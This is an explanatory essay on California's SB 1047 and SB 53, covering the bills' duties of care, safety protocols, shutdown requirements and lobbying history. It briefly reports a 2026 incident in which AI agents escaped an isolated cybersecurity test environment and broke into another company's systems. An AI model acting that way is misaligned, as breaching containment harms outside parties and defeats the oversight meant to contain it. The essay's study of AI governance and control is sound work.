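# California's SB 1047 and SB 53: whether concern about AI catastrophe leads to outside rules or in-house fixes

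## The complaint about AI risk concern, and the bill used to test it

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have put legal duties on the companies that build the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Groups that fear mass-casualty disasters from AI sponsored the bill, and most of the large AI companies opposed it or asked for changes. The legislature passed it that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. California adopted a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025.

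Some critics of the AI industry argue that fear of dangerous AI, especially AI that escapes its makers' control, leads people to favor technical fixes that the companies carry out themselves. Others reply that in California, people with that fear asked for a law, SB 1047, and the companies fought it. To judge between these views, readers need to know which duties the bill contained, who supported or opposed each one, and how much of the bill remained in SB 53, the 2025 law.

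### Terms

A developer trains an AI model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, using an enormous set of examples. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Lawmakers favor it as a rough measure of capability because more computation has tended to produce more capable models, and a developer can estimate it before the model exists. *Frontier model* is a loose term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

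According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the June 2024 version of SB 1047 defined a *covered model* as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or a large fine-tune (a further round of training) of such a model. The staff wrote that no such model was yet known to exist. The March version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no cost threshold and also covered any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model above the compute threshold.

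*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. *Misuse* means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. In a well-known case of misalignment from July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classed this as a misalignment incident, as Großmann (2026) notes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Großmann also warns that people use "misalignment" more loosely for any AI behaviour that turns out badly, which makes it a catch-all explanation for failure. He prefers to judge a system against a target fixed beforehand, much as courts in negligence cases ask what a person could have known at the time.

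SB 1047 covered both kinds of danger. Its list of "critical harms" included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and very costly cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which are mainly dangers of misuse. The item closest to misalignment was mass casualties or $500 million of damage caused by a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it.

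An *in-house remedy* is a safeguard that a company designs, runs and can change by itself, such as safety training or a voluntary testing policy. An *outside obligation* is a legal duty that someone other than the company can enforce. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a policy think tank, many companies had voluntarily agreed to test their models before release, but no law required them to. SB 1047 was meant to change this. The two categories can overlap, as when a legislature orders a company to write its own safety plan and lets the attorney general sue if the company ignores it.

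### The complaint

If people describe AI danger as a fault in the machine, the obvious remedy is to repair the machine, and only the company's engineers are in a position to do that. The company then appears to be the one dealing with the danger, and outside rules get less attention. Even a sincere researcher at a sincere company could bring this about.

The fullest short statement of the complaint is an essay in The Conversation about alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems behave as people want. *What is AI alignment?* argues that treating alignment as a technical problem "puts power in the wrong place", because technologists end up deciding which risks and values count when public debate and democratic institutions should settle the rules. It adds that talk of alignment casts AI companies as guardians who protect users from rogue AI, when these companies develop the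 systems that may do the harm. Its example is OpenAI's "superalignment" plan to build an AI of roughly human ability and then use it to help align a more powerful one. The plan takes place entirely inside OpenAI and does not address labour practices, misappropriated data or surveillance. The essay accepts that alignment research is useful but objects to the framing.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) credits Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who formerly worked on AI ethics at Google, and Émile Torres with a related argument, that a narrow technical focus, combined with the idea that misaligned AI threatens human survival, helps the firms that build and deploy AI evade accountability. Gebru explained part of how this happens in an interview with The Markup. She said that describing models as intelligent humanises them in a way that lets companies give up their responsibility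 to build safe systems. She was objecting to the word "intelligent", but her point involves the same shift of blame from the company to the model.

Financial incentives are another reason. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* also quotes Dai (2025), who argues that they often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". A method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell, so a company has reason to fund that work first, whether or not it reduces long-term harm.

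The break-ins of 2026 gave critics new examples to support the complaint. Bernard Montel, a technical executive at the security firm Tenable, told TechRadar in *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’* (2026) that the label "rogue" gives vendors a scapegoat. He said it draws companies' effort away from strict permissions and isolated test environments, and distracts regulators from enforcing legal liability. A technology law scholar makes the same point about news coverage in Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026), arguing that headlines about rogue agents suggest the companies could have done little, although computer scientists have known for decades that software with a fixed goal and no stated limits may try anything that reaches the goal. Montel's firm sells security, so his support for hard technical controls is unsurprising, but he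 also calls for liability, certification and insurance, which would let outsiders compel companies to adopt those controls.

These writers argue from how language affects an audience, but there is evidence on the other side. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, an essay sympathetic to the complaint, calls superintelligent AI an "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's phrase for something that absorbs blame so that nobody is held responsible. Yet the essay concedes that the latest round of alarm has more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation. McCabe, in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, reports that an unlikely coalition formed after the 2026 attacks to demand that the companies be held legally responsible. According to Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, a California law called AB 316 bars defendants in civil suits over harm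 from AI from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though other defences remain, such as whether the harm was foreseeable. The law could support the critics, since legislators evidently thought the excuse worth forbidding, but it could equally suggest that talk of autonomous machines did not distract them for long.

The complaint also moves from "the fault is in the machine" to "let the company fix it" by assuming that the company can fix it. Someone who thinks the machine is faulty and the engineers do not know how to repair it has a strong reason to want outside force. Großmann cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups to worry about superhuman AI, as an example of treating alignment as a puzzle with a final solution, and he argues that technical work should complement political and institutional measures. But the institute, as he quotes it, wants all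 AI development to stop until somebody solves the alignment problem, which is not an in-house remedy.

### The stronger claim about motives

Critics often mix the complaint with an accusation that companies promote talk of catastrophe on purpose, for profit or to keep regulators away. Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) argues that claims that a product could end humanity flatter its makers and may draw investment while the companies have not found a path to profit. It adds that executives have issued warnings while promoting their own security products. On regulation, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called existential-risk narratives "a play to take all the air out of the room" and so prevent meaningful action in the present.

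The accusation is about intent and the complaint is about effect, so evidence that executives privately believe their own warnings would weaken the accusation but not the complaint. The Contrarian, which comes close to making the accusation, allows that there are plenty of true believers. Companies' opposition to a catastrophe bill is weaker evidence against the accusation than it first seems, because a company could talk about extinction to impress investors and still fight a law written as if the risk were real. The opposition does count against one version of the accusation, that firms wanted this kind of regulation to shut out competitors.

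### The reply that points to SB 1047

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, published the reply in two pieces in August 2024, while the bill was awaiting a vote in the Assembly. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) compared the companies' public warnings with their conduct. Their leaders had warned of possible extinction and said regulation was needed, but now they and their trade groups argued that it was too soon to regulate or that this was the wrong regulation. Lovely wrote that Western companies were mostly regulating themselves and had not fully kept their own voluntary commitments.

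His newsletter followed a day later with Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*. This second piece quotes Myers West and answers her with SB 1047. People worried about catastrophic AI had helped to draft the bill, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was a co-sponsor, and the industry's opposition was fierce and nearly uniform. He offers three reasons for this opposition:

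- The bill applied to harms far short of extinction, from $500 million of damage or a mass-casualty event.
- It relied on liability. A licensing scheme might favour established firms, but no firm wants more exposure to lawsuits.
- The leaders of the companies really do think their products could be dangerous.

He does not explain the third reason. Presumably a company that thinks its product might cause a disaster has the most to fear from having to pay for the damage.

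Teri Olle, whose group Economic Security California co-sponsored the bill, told Lovely that its real subject was who decides the safety standards for a powerful technology. She said the few people who decide now could fit in a minivan. Critics of alignment could have made the same argument, which is close to The Conversation's demand that public institutions settle the rules, but Olle's group was sponsoring a bill about AI catastrophe.

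Lovely's reply to Myers West addresses only the accusation about motives. That risk-concerned groups sought a law shows that their worry did not stop them from wanting one, but the law might still have consisted mostly of work by company engineers. The bill is also an imperfect test of worry about misalignment, because several of the harms it covers come from misuse. Wiener, Olle and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth group Encode Justice, which also co-sponsored the bill, all told Lovely that they were thinking far more about catastrophes than about extinction. The companies were divided too. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blog post from the supporters' side, reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, that xAI supported it, and that Anthropic wavered and then came out in support after Lovely's pieces had appeared.

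The Assembly committee's staff analysis opens with a June 2024 open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who feared, among other things, loss of control over autonomous systems. The signatories wrote that companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that special corporate governance structures would not be enough to change this. The critics make the same argument, but the signatories addressed their requests to the companies, calling on them to commit to principles of openness.

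Alex Hanna, then head of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told KQED for *How California lawmakers' AI bills could set a new code of conduct* that SB 1047 showed lawmakers focusing too much on existential risk and too little on discrimination. She would rather have seen them consider a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations. Lovely responds to this kind of objection that a catastrophe bill could at most use up political capital that other causes need, and he notes that many of SB 1047's opponents praised bills on immediate harms. Hanna's objection still holds in one respect, because outside rules can impose real obligations but cover the wrong harms.

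### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a page that tracks the bill, lists ten amended texts between March and late August. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. On 15 August the Assembly's appropriations committee approved it with amendments, one of which removed a proposed state oversight office. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes on 29 August by 30 votes to 9. The bill went to Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September.

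Published counts of the Assembly vote differ. *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) gives 41 to 9, *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) gives 41 to 7, and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* (Senator Scott Wiener's office) gives 49 to 15. The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), lists by name 48 members voting for and 16 against. The early counts may have missed votes that members added or changed later that day. The journal records one such change on a different bill.

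SB 53 followed in 2025, with Wiener again as its author. It kept some of the earlier bill's duties and left out others.

### What each view predicts

The complaint and the reply lead to different expectations about the bill's history, and one can check them duty by duty.

| | If the complaint is right | If the reply is right |
|---|---|---|
| What the bill demanded | Mostly work that a company does on its own model: tests, plans and controls of its own design | Duties that an outsider can check and enforce, with penalties |
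| Who asked and who resisted | Risk-concerned groups ask for technical safeguards, other groups press for outside enforcement, and companies object little | Risk-concerned groups ask for enforcement, and companies resist hardest where a duty takes decisions out of their hands |
| What survived | Company plans and testing survive, and the risk-concerned groups give up the rest without much of a fight | Some outside duties survive, and others fall to company pressure over the groups' objections |

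Those who suspect the companies' motives should expect the companies to welcome a law about remote catastrophes, or at least prefer it to rules about present harms, and to use it to hold off those rules.

On the last row, the explanations in the two columns could lead to much the same statute. If SB 53 turned out to consist largely of duties to write and publish plans, a critic could say that fear of misaligned machines leads to this kind of law, and a defender could say that the companies had bargained the bill down to it. The law's text would fit both accounts, so choosing between them requires the letters, amendments and public positions, which record who asked for each deletion and who objected.

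The first row has its own difficulty because a single duty can belong in both columns. SB 1047's central requirement was that a company write its own safety plan, which the state could enforce.

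## The duty of care and the company-written safety protocol

The safety plan was one of several duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled text that both houses passed and sent to the governor. The bill set duties for developers before they began training a model and more before they used or released it. It also barred release if an unreasonable risk of disaster remained. Whether these duties applied to a company depended on how the bill defined "covered model" and "critical harm."

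### Which models the bill covered

For a new model, the final text kept the June version's two thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. A fine-tune of a covered model also counted as a covered model if it took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The developer would make its own reasonable estimate of the cost, using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would reset the two operation counts each year. The dollar amounts would stay in the statute and change only with inflation.

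As computing gets cheaper, the bill's dollar thresholds, rather than its operation counts, start to decide which developers it covers. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, then 3×10^25 operations cost $30 million, so the $10 million floor excludes no fine-tune large enough to count. At a third of that price, a new model needs 3×10^26 operations to reach $100 million. The bill would therefore have covered only the companies that spend the most, however low the agency set the operation counts. Trade groups argued that size was a poor guide to danger, an objection the governor repeated in his veto.

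People copy models, connect them to other software and train them further, so the bill also made developers responsible for "derivatives" of their models. An earlier draft exempted derivatives from most duties, even if the original developer still owned them. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that a developer could train a model, copy it unchanged to other machines and claim the exemption for the copy. The committee closed this gap in June 2024.

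Fine-tuning was harder to deal with. The June draft left the original developer responsible until someone else had fine-tuned the model with 3×10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation needed to train a model at the threshold. The committee's staff doubted that anyone could guarantee a model's safety across that range of fine-tuning. According to leaked figures, which staff treated with caution, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. OpenAI said that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which staff converted to roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data. The committee responded by letting a state body adjust the fine-tuning threshold as evidence came in.

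The $10 million floor was added in August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, presented it in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as protection for people who build on openly released models. Anyone who spent less was not a "developer" and had no duties under the bill. The final text also uses the $10 million figure in its definition of a derivative, so, read literally, a copy fine-tuned for less is neither a covered model nor a derivative. This is probably a drafting mistake, since cheap fine-tuning was the staff's concern. Harm done with such a copy might still have counted as "materially enabled" by the original model.

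### Critical harms, by misuse and by misalignment

The final text has four kinds of critical harm, and most of them could come about in both ways.

| Critical harm | By misuse | By misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | A person uses the model's help to make or use the weapon | The model sets about this by itself |
| Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | An attacker gets precise instructions from the model, or orders it to attack | The model attacks without anyone's order |
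| Conduct by a model under limited oversight that would be a crime if a person did it, and that causes mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more | Someone sets the model a criminal task and leaves it to work | The model commits the act in pursuit of an aim its developer did not intend |
| Other grave harm to public safety of comparable severity | Possible | Possible |

Even the item on limited oversight can apply when the AI has not malfunctioned, since a criminal could start an autonomous program and leave it running with limited oversight. The difference between misuse and malfunction mattered little for enforcement, because the developer had the same duty in both cases.

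The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called in 2023 for a pause in training the largest models, supported the bill but wanted a wider list of harms. It wrote to the Senate that $500 million was a remarkably high bar that developers could hardly assess in early tests. The institute asked lawmakers to drop the figure for cyberattacks and criminal conduct, and to count property damage from weapons as well as deaths. The legislature kept the figure and left property damage out of the weapons item, but it added mass casualties as an alternative to the dollar amount for cyberattacks and criminal conduct.

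The bill also excluded some harms. Early drafts counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. The Assembly committee's staff noted that if an autonomous robot went on a stabbing spree, its maker might escape the bill because the maker could as easily have used a knife. The committee replaced the test with a narrower exclusion for harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere. In August the bill's author narrowed the exclusion again, to information that an ordinary person could reasonably get. Calvin gave the example of a bioweapon recipe that only an expert could piece together from obscure virology papers. Under the August version, the recipe would count as the model's contribution even though every paper was public.

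### When a machine acts and a company answers

The item on limited oversight uses criminal law to describe what a machine does. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended in the Senate on 16 April, the item covered any autonomous conduct that would violate the Penal Code if a human did it. The June draft narrowed this to conduct that would be a serious or violent felony if committed by a human "with the requisite mental state". The enrolled text refers instead to crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and includes soliciting or aiding such crimes. It also replaced "autonomously" with limited human oversight, intervention or supervision, which a court can check from records of who was watching.

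The bill used the crime only as a standard for judging the conduct, so nobody had to show that the model intended anything. The model was not the defendant; the bill placed its duties on a "developer", defined as a person who trains a covered model, and "person" meant an individual, a company or some other private body.

Developers also had to take reasonable care that people could accurately trace a model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model. The April version required harms to be traceable to the model "and any user responsible", but the final version left out the user. Tracing a harm to a model also identifies its developer, and a separate clause voided contracts in which a company tried to shift its liability to customers as a condition of access.

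Critics such as Montel worry about reports that an AI has "gone rogue" because the label gives the vendor a scapegoat. Under SB 1047, evidence that a model had acted without supervision would have helped establish that a critical harm had occurred. To prove the company at fault, the state would still have had to show a breach of duty, such as a lack of reasonable care. But the company could not have defended itself by saying only that nobody told the model to do it.

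The clearest argument for holding developers to a duty of care came from a developer, Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models. In a letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee, it argued that courts rightly don't hold a laptop manufacturer liable when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. AI developers can in principle train a model to refuse destructive uses and avoid destructive behaviour, so Anthropic argued that they have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. Critics complain that because engineers can shape how a model behaves, they end up in charge of the remedy. Anthropic's argument uses the same fact to support a legal duty that the engineers' employer can breach.

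### Duties before training and before release

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and tampering, including by skilled and well-funded attackers, and be able to shut it down. It also had to adopt the written safety and security protocol, which had to specify protections that would meet the duty of reasonable care if they worked. The protocol had to set out a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and explain how the tests accounted for later modification. Developers also had to consider whether someone could use the model to create another dangerous one. Finally, the protocol had to state the conditions for a full shutdown and how the company could amend the document.

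The requirements in the protocol had to be objective and detailed enough for a third party to tell whether the company had met them. The company then had to follow the protocol as written, make senior staff responsible for it, review it every year and publish a copy, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information. The attorney general could demand the full version. The company also had a general duty to take reasonable care to put in place other appropriate measures against unreasonable risks, whether or not the protocol included them.

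Once it had trained the model, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. These duties applied before any use beyond training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law, so a company would have had to complete them even before using a new model on its own software. A rule that covered only sales would miss the damage a misaligned model could do inside the company that built it.

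The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began in an internal cybersecurity test, and OpenAI could have argued that the exception for reasonable evaluation covered it. If it did, the pre-release duties would not yet have applied, but the general duty of care and the duty to secure the model would have.

Finally, the bill barred a developer from using a covered model outside those exceptions, or releasing it, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The draft that reached the Assembly required developers to "refrain" from release. The committee's staff found in a dictionary that refraining can mean holding back from a passing impulse, concluded that the clause arguably required a developer only to try its best, and rewrote it as a prohibition.

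The legislature also dropped the April version's ban on starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained that an individual, "or the covered model itself", might use the model's dangerous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The April version also required developers to re-examine their safeguards periodically to ensure that neither the model nor its users could remove or bypass them. The enrolled text kept the re-examination and made it yearly, but removed that purpose. The two deleted passages were among the draft's plainest references to a machine working against its makers.

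No official had to approve a release. The Assembly committee's staff stressed that the bill created no licensing regime. The company judged whether the risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could dispute that judgement in court afterwards.

### The limited duty exemption

Under early versions of SB 1047, a developer could have avoided most of the bill's requirements by judging its own model harmless. The March version called this judgement a "positive safety determination", and the April version called it the "limited duty exemption". A developer could claim it only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after leaving a margin for safety and allowing for later modification. A model could also qualify if it would perform worse on all the relevant benchmarks than one that clearly lacked such capabilities.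 The developer had to certify its conclusion to the state under penalty of perjury. If it had erred in good faith, it could report the error within 30 days of the end of training and stop running the model until it complied with the rest of the bill.

The developer could make this judgement before training. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of trade associations, called this a "perpetual catch-22", arguing that a developer had to test a model to know that it was safe and train it in order to test it, but could not train it before knowing. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee answered that the coalition had misread the draft. They said a developer had to determine whether it could rule out danger, but if it could not, it could still train the model with the safeguards in place. The staff expected most developers to need the safeguards, because models of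 this size were so powerful that few companies could be sure in advance that one was safe.

The staff were right about the wording, and the April text went further by making the determination optional. The coalition still had a point about the exemption itself, since a promise about a model that does not exist is weak evidence of safety. In June the Assembly committee took up the objection and removed the exemption. Its staff also argued, as the coalition had not, that if the bill assumed models above a certain size were risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely.

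An industry complaint led to a broader duty, under which every developer of a covered model would have to write a protocol and assess its model. Removing the exemption also brought SB 1047 closer to an outside obligation, because the exemption had depended on a company's own word more than any other part of the bill did.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The other major change in wording favored the companies. In April the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a developer complying with it would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that the developer's safeguards would be sufficient to prevent critical harms. The June draft still required assurance, but the developer now had to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. In August the bill's author replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout.

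Assurance concerns how confident the public can be that a disaster will not happen, while a duty of care concerns the developer's conduct. A developer could therefore take every sensible precaution and still have a disaster without breaching the duty. Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. He added that reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation, is the most common standard in existing tort law, the law of civil wrongs.

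Outsiders mostly saw the change as a weakening. *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, described it as relaxing the language. The bill's opponents were still dissatisfied. SC Media quoted a critic who asked who would evaluate reasonable care and whether it would be a government board, while Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz called the amendments "window dressing". Under the bill, courts would evaluate reasonable care in suits brought by the attorney general. It is fair to doubt whether judges and juries could do this well for a technology with so few precedents.

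California law already had a version of the standard. According to the Senate committee's analysis, people are responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property. A victim of an AI disaster could therefore have sued without SB 1047. The bill explicitly extended the duty to harms that a developer materially enabled but someone else carried out, for which an ordinary negligence claim is harder. It also let the state sue and required companies to keep the documents a court would need.

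The August amendments directed courts to consider four factors as "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of the developer's protocol; how faithfully the developer had followed it; whether it was inferior, comparable or superior to the protocols of developers with comparably powerful models; and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. The April version had much the same list, but only as a basis for jury instructions that a state office would draft and courts could ignore.

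### Self-regulation with legal force, or an outside standard

One can see a company-written protocol as self-regulation with legal force, and much of the evidence for that view came from the bill's defenders. Senate staff noted that seven companies had promised the White House in 2023 to test their models internally and externally before release and to protect the trained parameters from theft. They concluded that the firms facing regulation had already committed to similar safeguards. Assembly staff argued that the requirements were not onerous because the risk assessments broadly matched procedures the developers already claimed to follow.

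Several companies also had the kind of document the bill required. In its letter, Anthropic described SB 1047's protocols as "broadly similar in spirit" to its own Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and a policy of the start-up Magic. Each was a voluntary scheme for testing new models for catastrophic capabilities and tightening safeguards when a model crossed a threshold. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks. Anthropic had applied its own policy to two product launches and found the burden reasonable.

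As the bill was amended, outside bodies lost most of their say over what went into the protocol. The April version required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included guidance from the federal standards institute NIST and a new state office, as well as the industry's best practices. The state office could also set further criteria for the protocol. Trade groups objected that nobody knew yet what would count as best practice, and the Senate committee's staff agreed that the wording was arguably too vague. The final text required developers only to "consider" such guidance. They would have chosen their own tests and safeguards, and a court would have judged these partly by comparing them with competitors' choices.

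The Future of Life Institute feared AI catastrophe but was not content with company-run safety work, and it made the same complaint as the bill's critics. It argued for independent audits, telling the Senate that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework".

The case for an outside standard begins with the fact that the duty of care required more of a company than writing a plan and following it. A weak plan counted against the company, and so did a strong plan that its staff ignored. Because no factor was conclusive, a court could have found a company's protocol inadequate even if it matched every rival's. The duty also applied directly to the safeguards before release, and no protocol could make it lawful to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

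Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 proposed a milder approach. Companies would publish a safety protocol, but the state would neither prescribe nor enforce its contents, and a court would weigh its quality only after a catastrophe. Companies would have come close to regulating themselves until a disaster, when an outside standard would have applied. The legislature adopted the idea of treating the protocol's quality as evidence of care, but kept the required contents and the ban on release in the bill.

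The text as a whole fits the second interpretation better, but the first might have described daily practice more accurately. Apart from some penalties for whistleblower violations and for cloud operators and auditors, the August amendments let the state collect civil penalties only where a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The state could still ask a court for an order, but Calvin acknowledged that the bar for one was high. A company's own view of reasonable care would mostly have stood until something went badly wrong, and a judge might not have examined a protocol closely until after a mass-casualty event.

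### What a voluntary commitment can lose

Even so, a duty in a statute differs from a promise in a company policy, as Anthropic's 2026 revision of its own policy illustrates. The company had published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set capability levels and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

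Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic describes its new safety roadmap as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments.

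Williams and Freund list other losses. Anthropic moved protection against model theft by state-level attackers from its commitments to its recommendations for the industry. It dropped its promise to make an affirmative case, once its models could do the work of a junior AI researcher, that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories and deleted its references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing without making them a formal category. SB 1047 listed all three dangers among its critical harms, and developers could not have removed any of them.

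The change was smaller than it may sound, and it brought some gains. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish reports on overall risk every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally. The old pledge had always had exceptions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second allowed it if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not have kept. They worry that other companies will lower their own commitments without adding transparency.

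They also report a flaw that Anthropic saw in its old policy. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. SB 1047 could have created a similar incentive, since a developer that documented a danger would have given the attorney general evidence. To counter this, the bill required the assessment and made the rigour of the investigation a factor in reasonable care, so a developer that avoided looking for dangers would also have risked liability.

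The bill also would not have preserved a pledge to pause. A company could have deleted one by amending its protocol through the procedure it had described there, provided that it published any material change within 30 days. Anthropic revises its policy often. The changelog in a later edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July. A company could not have revised the bill's duty of care or its ban on release.

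Anthropic's reasoning supports outside rules. Its 2026 policy states that its industry-wide recommendations would probably be best carried out by third parties that govern all relevant developers, deciding who must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. This goes further than SB 1047, which would not have required outside approval before a model's release. Williams and Freund reply that a company that believes this should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

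If SB 1047 had become law, a developer might have made the same argument in court, that holding back a dangerous model was pointless when a less careful rival was about to release one. The ban had no exception for that situation. The comparison with other developers' protocols might have helped the company indirectly, because if the whole industry had relaxed its frameworks, each firm's plan would still have looked comparable to the rest. A judge would then have had to decide how much weight to give the comparison, which the bill called relevant but not conclusive.

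## The shutdown requirement and the dispute over open-weight models

SB 1047 also required developers to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. The California Legislature's enrolled text defined this as stopping the training, and stopping the model and all its derivatives that the developer controlled. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, but not the copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The requirement therefore became part of a wider dispute over whether the bill would end the open release of large models.

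### Two off switches

The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down but did not say when they had to do it. Each developer set those conditions in its own safety and security protocol, which it then had to follow. If a company had written that it would shut down any model that disabled its own monitoring, then kept such a model running because customers were paying for it, the attorney general could have pointed to a clear breach. Vaguer conditions would have been harder to breach, though a court could have counted the vagueness against the company.

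Shutting down a widely used model can also do damage, for instance if an electricity company depends on it. The final text required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The April and June drafts had no such clause. The clause left the decision with the developer and did not forbid a disruptive shutdown.

The California Legislature's text of 5 June would also have let a court order a shutdown in a suit by the attorney general, or order deletion of the model and its parameters in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called such remedies extraordinary in a letter to Wiener and warned that start-ups building on a model could suddenly lose access to it. The enrolled text named neither remedy, but it kept injunctions and "any other relief that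 the court deems appropriate", so a judge could probably still have ordered a shutdown.

The bill also placed a shutdown requirement on compute providers, the companies that rent out computing clusters. It covered any cluster of fast-networked computers able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical limit, would need between eleven and twelve days to reach 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the provider had to check the customer's identity and be able to promptly cut off any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

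Under the April and early June drafts, providers needed this power only "in the event of an emergency", which the drafts did not define. The final wording dropped that condition and applied to all "models", so a provider had to be able to stop everything such a customer was running, including models far below the bill's thresholds. Like the developer's duty, it did not state when the provider should act. It also lacked the instruction to consider critical infrastructure, although cutting off a large customer could be just as disruptive.

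A developer that rented its machines would thus have controlled one off switch, and a different company would have controlled another.

### How the definition shrank

The legislature rewrote "full shutdown" several times between April and August 2024.

| Text | What a full shutdown had to stop |
|---|---|
| 16 April | The model and all copies and derivatives on computers held by any "person" |
| 5 June | The model and all copies and derivatives on computers held by the original developer or a cluster operator, except under certain licences |
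| Assembly committee's amendments, 18 June | Training, the covered model, and derivatives the developer controls |
| Enrolled text, August | Training, and the covered model and derivatives the developer controls |

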